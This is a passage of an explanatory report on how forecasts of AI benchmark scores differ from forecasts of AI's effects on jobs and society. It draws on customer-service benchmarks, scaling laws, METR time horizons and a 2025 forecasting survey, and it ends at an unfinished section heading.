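# Why forecasting AI benchmark gains differs from forecasting AI's effects on society

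## What lies between a benchmark score and an effect on society?

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) predict how well systems will score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Others predict how AI will affect jobs, economic growth, security or the risk of catastrophe. Governments and companies mostly need to know about these effects, but benchmark data are easier to get, so forecasters may be tempted to infer the effects from rising scores.

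Customer service shows how much benchmark gains and effects on society can differ. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, June 2024) introduced a benchmark in which an AI system works as a service agent for an online shop or an airline. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 99.3% on the telecoms tasks of the successor benchmark, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they clearly rose a lot in under two years.

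Predictions of the effect were just as steep. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone". *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) contrasts his remark with continuing growth in the Philippines. In October 2025 Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 321 heads of customer service. Only 20% had cut staff because of AI, and 55% had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. Worldwide call-centre headcount did fall, and by October 2026 it was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. This is far from the disappearance Altman predicted. The change also differed between countries, and in many firms the same staff served more people.

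### The chain from compute to effect

Several quantities lie between the training of a model and a change in employment, and different people measure each of them.

| Quantity | What it would be in customer service | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations in the training of the underlying model | The developer; outsiders estimate it |
| Benchmark score | Share of simulated requests that the AI resolves correctly | Academics and companies that sell AI agents |
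| Ability at real work | Share of real requests it resolves, and how customers rate it | Firms that run trials, sometimes with academics |
| Adoption | Share of customer contacts that AI handles | Mostly surveys of managers |
| Change in what people and firms do | Hiring, layoffs, new duties, customers insisting on a human | Surveys of managers and customers |
| Total effect after adaptation | Employment, pay and service quality across the industry | Payroll processors, labour-data firms, statistics offices |

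Developers know their own training compute but often keep it private. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that a given level of input does not determine the resulting level of capability.

The benchmark score is much easier to inspect. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer from a written brief, such as one who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent being tested has the company's rules and software tools for reading and changing its database. It passes only if the database ends up in the single correct state and the customer has received every required piece of information. Yao and colleagues also estimated how often GPT-4o would succeed at the same shop task eight times out of eight, and got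 about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, eight independent tries at its average success rate of 61% would all succeed only about 2% of the time (0.61 to the eighth power). So the model must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a firm would want to know but can't learn from the average. The benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds and deploys service agents, though it published the code for others to check.

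AI agents can do worse with people than with simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the τ-bench tasks and the agent fixed and had 451 people play the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with them, compared with as much as 77.8% with simulated customers, which tended to be more polite and to give more information at once. Because the people were playing a role, the success rate with real customers may be different still.

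*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised trial with actual customers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The trial ran in August 2024, so the AI in it is old by now. Alibaba classed only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats as standard enough for the AI, and the AI finished 35% of the chats it took on without a human stepping in. Together, these figures imply that a fully deployed system would have handled roughly 2% of the workload alone. Average chat time fell by 3.2%. Customers rated the AI-eligible chats about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale, while ratings for all the other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers had more attention to spare for them. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted that rise from a benchmark.

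Adoption means the use of a technology by people and firms, as distinct from its availability. Before a firm can use a service agent, someone has to build it from scattered records and rules that only a few employees remember. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models do this job. The best AI-built agents passed 23.9% of the test conversations, while a reference version written by experts passed 82.2%. Evidently, a model can perform well as an agent that someone else has set up and still be poor at setting one up.

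The natural measure of AI adoption in customer service is the share of customer contacts that AI handles, but surveys often record spending instead. Gartner (2026) found that in spring 2026, customer service leaders' spending on AI had risen by 38%, while their overall budgets had risen by 2%. But a department can buy a lot of software and route few customers to it.

Survey findings on what firms then do with their staff depend a good deal on the wording of the question. In April, Gartner (2026) published more answers from what seems to be the same autumn 2025 survey of 321 people that produced the 20% figure. Of the leaders surveyed, 63% were reducing frontline headcount gradually through attrition, 31% had made or were planning layoffs in response to AI, and 85% were adding new tasks to agents' jobs. A forecast that most firms would shrink their service staff because of AI could look right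 or wrong depending on which answer one uses.

Adaptation covers the changes that people, firms, attackers, defenders or governments make in response to AI. Customers adapt, and firms may reverse course. Of the 3,566 customers Gartner (2026) surveyed in February and March, half found service easier when companies used generative AI, but 87% called it essential to be able to reach a human. Gartner (2026) also predicted in February that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, though it is too early to check that forecast. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that companies buy more service as AI makes it cheaper (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). The growth in the Philippines fits his argument, but it began well before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence that AI is the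 reason.

Sometimes an effect alters its own cause, which is called feedback. In January Gartner (2026) forecast that AI-related regulatory changes would raise the volume of human-assisted service by 30% by 2028. If such rules are a reaction to automated service, the adoption of AI would be slowing its own spread. Feedback can also work in the other direction, as when AI speeds up AI research and so raises benchmark scores.

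Researchers who measure AI's total effect on society use data quite different from benchmark scores. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from the US payroll company ADP and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service and software engineering. Because this decline is relative to other workers, one cannot infer from it how total employment changed.

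The number of steps between a benchmark score and a social effect is a reason to expect effects to be harder to forecast than scores. Suppose a forecaster knows each of four steps only to within a factor of two. If all four errors go in the same direction, the final estimate can be off by a factor of 16. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is closer to a factor of four. But forecasters don't have to work step by step, which weakens this argument. They can look at employment directly, notice that it changes slowly, and predict that it will continue to change slowly.

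### Forecasts, feasibility estimates and scenarios

Three months before ChatGPT appeared, Gartner (2022) forecast that in 2026 conversational AI would cut the labour cost of call-centre agents by $80 billion and automate one in ten of their interactions, up from an estimated 1.6%. That forecast is now due. The automation figure is easier to check, because someone could count automated interactions. The $80 billion, about $4,700 for each of the 17 million agents Gartner thought there were, is the difference between what firms pay in wages and what they would have paid without AI, and company accounts don't record the second amount.

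A feasibility estimate describes what technology could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Many disputes over "failed predictions" arise from reading such an estimate as a forecast. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation. They had asked machine-learning experts whether the tasks of 70 occupations could be automated with the best current equipment and enough data, then used an algorithm to extend the judgements to another 632 occupations. Readers often took the result as a forecast of mass unemployment. Osborne and Frey (2018) replied in *Automation and the future of work* that it "wasn't even a prediction". They had given no timeline, and the original paper disclaimed any attempt to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear.

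They are right about what the paper said. But an estimate without a date can't be proved wrong, so it can't earn credit as a forecast either. The same is true of a Brookings Institution estimate that 86% of a customer service representative's tasks have high automation potential. Rogelberg cites it alongside rising employment in the Philippines, but the two figures don't conflict unless someone adds a rate of adoption and a date.

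A scenario is a coherent account of one way events could go. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. A scenario has not failed if events go differently, unless its author also attached a probability or an expected date, which would make it a forecast too.

There is no sharp line between scenarios and conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if something else happens. For example, a forecaster might say that if AI handles half of all customer contacts by 2028, service employment will probably be at least a fifth lower. Nobody can score this forecast unless AI reaches that share by then. Sarma and colleagues still want more conditional forecasts, because governments can often influence the condition and need to know what would follow from it.

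People may also disagree less than they seem to, because they are forecasting different links in the chain. An AI researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. An extreme example is a 2023 survey, cited by Sarma and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of labour being fully automated only by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap presumably reflects slow adoption, and some is probably due to the wording, since the two questions overlap so much.

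### How to score a forecast

The basic test of probability forecasts is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Because calibration alone is not a demanding test, forecasters also use the Brier score. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

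Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about customer service and three of the events happen. One forecaster gives each event a 30% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, and her score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) ÷ 10 = 0.21. Another gives an 80% chance to the three events that happen and to one that doesn't, and 10% to the other six. Because he separates the events that happen from most of those that don't, he gets a better (lower) score of (3 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 6 × 0.01) ÷ 10, or about 0.08.

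She did know the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. A base rate is a sensible starting point when many past cases resemble the new one, but for AI it is hard to choose those cases. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues mention both cases without claiming that either settles how fast AI will spread.

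A forecast of a quantity such as a score or a headcount should at least beat two mechanical rules. One is to predict that the quantity will stay at its present value (a no-change forecast), and the other is to predict that it will keep changing at its recent rate (trend extension). How hard these rules are to beat depends greatly on the quantity. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) moved the customer-service tasks from text to spoken conversation, and voice agents then improved from 30% of tasks in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026). A no-change forecast would have missed by 37 points. Extending the trend from April would have put the score above 100% before the end of the year, so trend extension on a benchmark has to level off as the score nears the maximum. For call-centre headcount, a no-change forecast from December 2023 would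 have been only about 5% out, and extending the previous decade's growth would have done worse.

Raw errors on benchmarks and on effects are therefore not comparable. A forecaster who had predicted 55% for the voice agents and a 2% fall in headcount would have missed the score by 12 points and the headcount by about 3% of its peak, so her employment forecast would look better. But her benchmark forecast would have been the bigger improvement over a forecast of no change, removing about two-thirds of its error, compared with less than two-fifths for headcount.

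A fair comparison therefore needs to score both kinds of forecast the same way, relative to what a mechanical rwould have achieved. It also needs the same horizon, since a one-year forecast of a score and a ten-year forecast of employment differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to AI. The same people should make both kinds of forecast. If specialists predict the benchmarks while executives with products to sell predict the effects, a difference in accuracy may only reflect who made the forecasts. Someone also has to set the questions before the answers are known, because people remember a remark like Altman's for its boldness and forget the dull forecasts that came true. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to judge calibration. Tournaments that put both kinds of question to one panel come closest to meeting these requirements.

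## Why can compute and benchmark scores be extrapolated, and where does this fail?

Two trends let forecasters predict benchmark scores about a year ahead. Language models' errors in predicting text shrink at a steady rate as developers use more compute in training. The general ability of the best models, estimated from many benchmarks, has risen by a similar amount each year. No theory guarantees that either trend will continue, and both have changed pace since early 2024.

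### Compute and loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. This stage is pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts: for each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average over all the tokens. Researchers found that loss falls roughly as a power of training compute, a relationship known as a scaling law:

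loss = E + A × compute^(−b)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A and b are constants that developers estimate from small training runs before they start a large one. If b were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would shrink the part of the loss above E by 11%, so the loss would keep falling, but by a smaller amount each time.

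Loss is smooth partly because it averages over a huge number of tokens, and partly because it gives partial credit. A model that raises the probability of the correct word from 10% to 20% lowers its loss, even if it still gives a wrong word a higher probability. The score on a pass-or-fail task doesn't improve until the answer becomes correct. Scores on tasks with many steps rise even more abruptly. If a task has 50 steps and a mistake in any of them means failure, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds on 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds on 8%, and at 99% on 61%.

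A good forecast of loss doesn't guarantee a good forecast of task scores. Developers can train a series of small models, relate their loss to their scores and extend the trend to a bigger model. This works fairly well on some multiple-choice tests but is much harder for tasks like writing code that has to run. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

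Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), developers have the model attempt tasks and strengthen whatever led to success. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on RL. Figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) show how much capability can vary between models with similar loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). GPT-4o had nearly the same loss as o3 but scored 127, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of that gap to RL.

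### Ability and score

Even a forecaster who knows how fast ability will rise has to work out what this does to a particular score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the AI model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steep the curve is. When C equals D, the score is 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of ability a year. The table applies that rate to an imaginary benchmark with a = 4.

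| Year | C − D | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.65 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | −1.10 | 1.2% | 1 point |
| 2 | −0.55 | 10% | 9 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 40 points |
| 4 | 0.55 | 90% | 40 points |
| 5 | 1.10 | 98.8% | 9 points |
| 6 | 1.65 | 99.9% | 1 point |

Ability rises by the same amount every year, but the score barely changes for two years, then jumps, then levels off. Extending the score's trend therefore gives poor forecasts. Assuming that year 2's gain repeats gives a forecast of 19% for year 3, when the true score is 50%. Assuming that year 4's gain repeats gives 130% for year 5.

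The remedy is to extrapolate the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), which equal a(C − D) and so rise linearly when ability does. But when scores are low, a few answers can change the forecast a lot. For example, if the best score on a 100-question benchmark was 1% last year and is 3% now, this method predicts 22% in two years. If the model had happened to get two more questions right, for a score of 5%, it would predict 59%. Ho and colleagues face a similar problem, because few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so their fit probably overstates how hard those benchmarks are.

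The steepness of a benchmark's curve reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a fitted curve for each benchmark it tracks. A steep curve is a sign that the benchmark will saturate quickly, meaning that scores will get too close to the ceiling to separate models.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

A single benchmark covers only part of the range of ability. Early language models would all score zero on a test of research mathematics, and nearly all recent ones would get full marks on an old test of common sense. A capability index covers a wider range by linking benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. If one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, the two scores indicate how much harder the second is. Researchers can then compare an older model tested only on the easy benchmark with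 a newer one tested only on the hard benchmark.

Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They adjusted every C, D and a until the curves were as close as possible to the actual scores. The units are arbitrary, so they fixed the scale by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On this scale, GPT-4.5 has a C of 2.09 and GPT-5 has a C of 2.65, a difference of roughly a year's progress.

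The fit used no information about release dates or compute, yet the ability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line. This is decent evidence of a real regularity, but it isn't conclusive. The choice of a logistic curve determines how large a unit at the top of the scale is relative to one at the bottom, and a different curve could bend the line.

One number also can't capture all the differences between models. Among benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit explained 71% of the variation on average. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test involving images. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed twelve benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor dominated, and that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. But under the methods that fitted best, several factors together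 predicted a left-out benchmark slightly better than a single index did. A forecaster can therefore predict much of a model's benchmark performance from its release date and one number, but will still be wrong about models with unusual strengths.

Forecasters can also use an index to predict a score indirectly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) contrasts predicting a score directly from the release date or training compute with predicting general ability first and then converting it into a score through an S-shaped curve. The indirect method helps most on benchmarks with a short history because it draws on the longer record of all the others, but it assumes that the new benchmark depends on the same general ability.

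### The length of tasks

The evaluation nonprofit METR uses a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate, using the logarithm of the human time as the measure of difficulty. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

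An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, so a two-hour horizon also doesn't mean two hours of an experienced employee's work. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% success, horizons inferred from a capability index are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measures on its own work.

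The horizon has grown exponentially since 2019. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. METR rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because growth shows no sign of slowing yet, so the data can't be used to estimate a ceiling. The doubling time was about seven months over the whole period but fell to about four months in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives a doubling time of four months, which means an eightfold increase a year.

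Forecasters could use either rate and claim to be extending the trend, but their forecasts would differ greatly. In November 2025 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Thirteen months of growth would take it to about 18 hours with the seven-month doubling time fitted to the whole history, and to 48 hours with the four-month doubling time fitted to only the recent part.

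The growth rate is nevertheless better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of progress at the current rate. It would not change the growth rate, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope would be in doubt if METR had tended to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

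Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth in time horizons may partly reflect models moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

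The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and lower estimates were also highly uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than a year. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed the human times for them, because timing a 100-hour task properly would mean paying several experts for weeks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, so one or two extra successes can noticeably lengthen a horizon.

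In November METR published an update that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement has also become harder. Models have improved faster than evaluators can build tests for them, so the newest points on the chart are the least certain, even though they matter most for a forecast.

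### How predictable is compute?

Companies order the chips and electricity for large training runs in advance, and a big data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so current orders and construction put a rough upper limit on next year's compute. Budgets limit it too. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from hardware economics and from investors risking their own money. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

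Capacity is a poor guide to training compute, because a company divides its chips among training, experiments and serving customers, and outsiders rarely see the split. Kaplan disclosed in December that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. This makes forecasting from compute harder, because even estimates of past compute were wrong, including those for some models that were the best in the world at release.

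The definition of training compute has also become less clear. Epoch AI notes that pretraining once made up 90–99% of it. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, on generating synthetic training data and on training small models with the outputs of large ones, and it isn't obvious how much of this to count.

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve more with the same compute, has dominated recent gains. Outside evidence points the same way but is very imprecise. Ho and colleagues assume that ability depends on training compute F as follows:

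C = k × ln(F) + b

They estimate k from families of Llama models, which Meta trained with the same methods at different sizes, and get about 0.168. Any rise in ability that isn't due to extra compute goes into b, which grew by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given level of ability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. Better methods accounted for a little over half of the total gain of 0.55 units a year.

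That factor of six has a range of 1 to 50, mainly because the Llama families give very different values of k. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60, based on the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and contrasts this with an earlier estimate of about 3 for pretraining alone.

If outsiders overestimated compute by the same factor every year, Kaplan's correction does not change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. But if that factor grew over time, compute rose more slowly than they thought, and methods must have improved faster to produce the same gains.

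In either case, chip orders account for only part of the rise in ability, and there is no similar record from which to predict next year's ideas. Compute still matters indirectly, because researchers need it to find and test better methods, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build this link into their model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They infer that slower growth in compute would also slow the growth of time horizons, because both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. For a one-year forecast, extending the index itself is probably safer, because it needs no estimate of compute. Estimates of compute are most useful in longer forecasts, for judging whether the trend can last.

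### When the trend breaks

The clearest break in the trend so far came in 2024. Ho and colleagues find that the ability of the best models rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI reports that growth in its index sped up by a similar 90%, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The likely cause is reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

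A forecaster who extended the old rate for a year and a half from April 2024 would have ended up about half a unit too low. Half a unit is less than a year's progress, but on the imaginary benchmark in the table it is enough to raise a score from 50% to 88%. This is one reason forecasters can understand the general trend reasonably well and still miss badly on a particular benchmark.

A break is also hard to recognise while it is happening. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months when the noise was moderate, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. The 2024 break was also absent from one of the four measures Epoch AI checked, which was built from a coding test called WeirdML. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers hadn't focused their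 RL training on such conditions.

The loss trend also broke, at a different time. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Extrapolating the earlier trend over time would therefore have predicted 2026 poorly, though the scaling law could still hold because it relates loss to compute, not to the date.

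Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though ability rose quickly over those almost three years. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from RL and other training after pretraining. Pretraining did not start to improve fast again until 2026. So the fairly steady rise in ability had different causes at different times. It is somewhat reassuring that developers found another source of gains when one slowed down, but the trend depends on their continuing to do so.

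The loss data are open to doubt because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the sample was small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed four difficulties with loss as a measure. One is that nobody knows the lowest value loss can reach, the E in the scaling law. As loss approaches E, a straight-line extrapolation will eventually predict too large a drop, and no one can say when.

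### Saturation, contamination and selection

Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and Zhu cites a review in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks had already saturated. Saturation makes forecasts look better than they are. In year 6 of the table, a no-change forecast is off by only one point, though it requires no understanding of AI. The ceiling may also be below 100%, because some benchmarks have wrong answers in their answer keys. A forecaster who doesn't know this will expect gains that a model can't make by answering correctly.

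Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in training data, raises a model's score without raising its ability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, but a fifth of the questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 68%. If forecasters treat the extra eight points as progress, they will predict too high a score on the next benchmark, where the questions are new. Sarma and colleagues say researchers have documented contamination in many widely used benchmarks. They recommend secret test sets and questions that change every month. Both reduce the problem, but changing the questions makes scores from different months harder to compare.

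Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a test without copying it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks in METR's critical range are hacking exercises and machine-learning problems, which use the skills that OpenAI says it trains its coding models for. This training does make the models better at those tasks, but the resulting trend may reflect the priorities of a few companies as much as any general law, and it could change when those priorities change.

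Finally, people tend to study benchmarks on which scores rose visibly over a year or two. A test that stays at zero for years attracts little attention, and one that saturates in a month soon drops out of use. The benchmarks that remain make progress look smoother and more predictable than a random sample of tests would. An index built from these benchmarks has some of the same bias. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. To find out how predictable benchmark scores are, researchers would have to choose the benchmarks before the scores came in, and count those that stayed flat or proved faulty along with the rest.

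## Have forecasters done worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks?

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best scores on five AI benchmarks for 2025, along with AI companies' revenue, public concern about AI, and the risk ratings OpenAI would give its own models. Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts with what happened. The median forecaster did well on most of the benchmarks, but predicted only about half the revenue the companies earned and about three times the public concern that pollsters found.

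On its own, this survey suggests that effects on society are harder to forecast than benchmark scores. But only two of its questions were about anything beyond what AI models can do, and forecasters in other contests have missed benchmark scores just as badly.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest found its respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Any bias in this group would probably be toward overestimating AI's progress and its effects.

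| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
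| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. That was already more than the median early respondent had expected for the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI finds that the early forecasts were about 30 points too low and the later ones about 10 points too high.

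Benchmarks can also change after people make their forecasts. An update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, so respondents had predicted the score on a somewhat different test.

The organisers had supplied out-of-date starting figures for Cybench and revenue, the two quantities that respondents underestimated most. They gave the best Cybench score as 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later acknowledged. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

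The starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still more than a quarter too low. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold.

Some people may also have misread the question, which asked for annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by 12), not the total for 2025. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, says on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she did. The mistake probably made little difference to her forecast of about $17 billion, since she got it by multiplying the starting figure, as she would have done anyway. Her forecasts were too high for almost all the benchmarks and much too low for revenue.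 She notes that this is the opposite of the common view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate usefulness.

The question on public concern used a Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. This is a crude measure, because it misses people who worry about AI but worry more about prices. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, wonders whether it also chose the wrong measure. Its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) calls AI's public salience the project's biggest predictive error, even though AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier.

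OpenAI's risk ratings fall between benchmarks and real-world effects. They reflect how dangerous OpenAI judged its models' abilities to be, not whether anyone had used them to cause harm. The median respondent gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues at first expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. Leaving it out would have improved the score to 0.14, which is fairly good.

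Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, though only 70% did for Cybench. For the real-world quantities, 73% of the ranges contained the answer for public concern and 58% did for revenue. This is decent evidence that respondents were more overconfident about the real-world quantities, but there were only two of them, and each had only one outcome. If revenue had grown a little more slowly, more of the ranges would have contained the answer.

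### The Metaculus tournament

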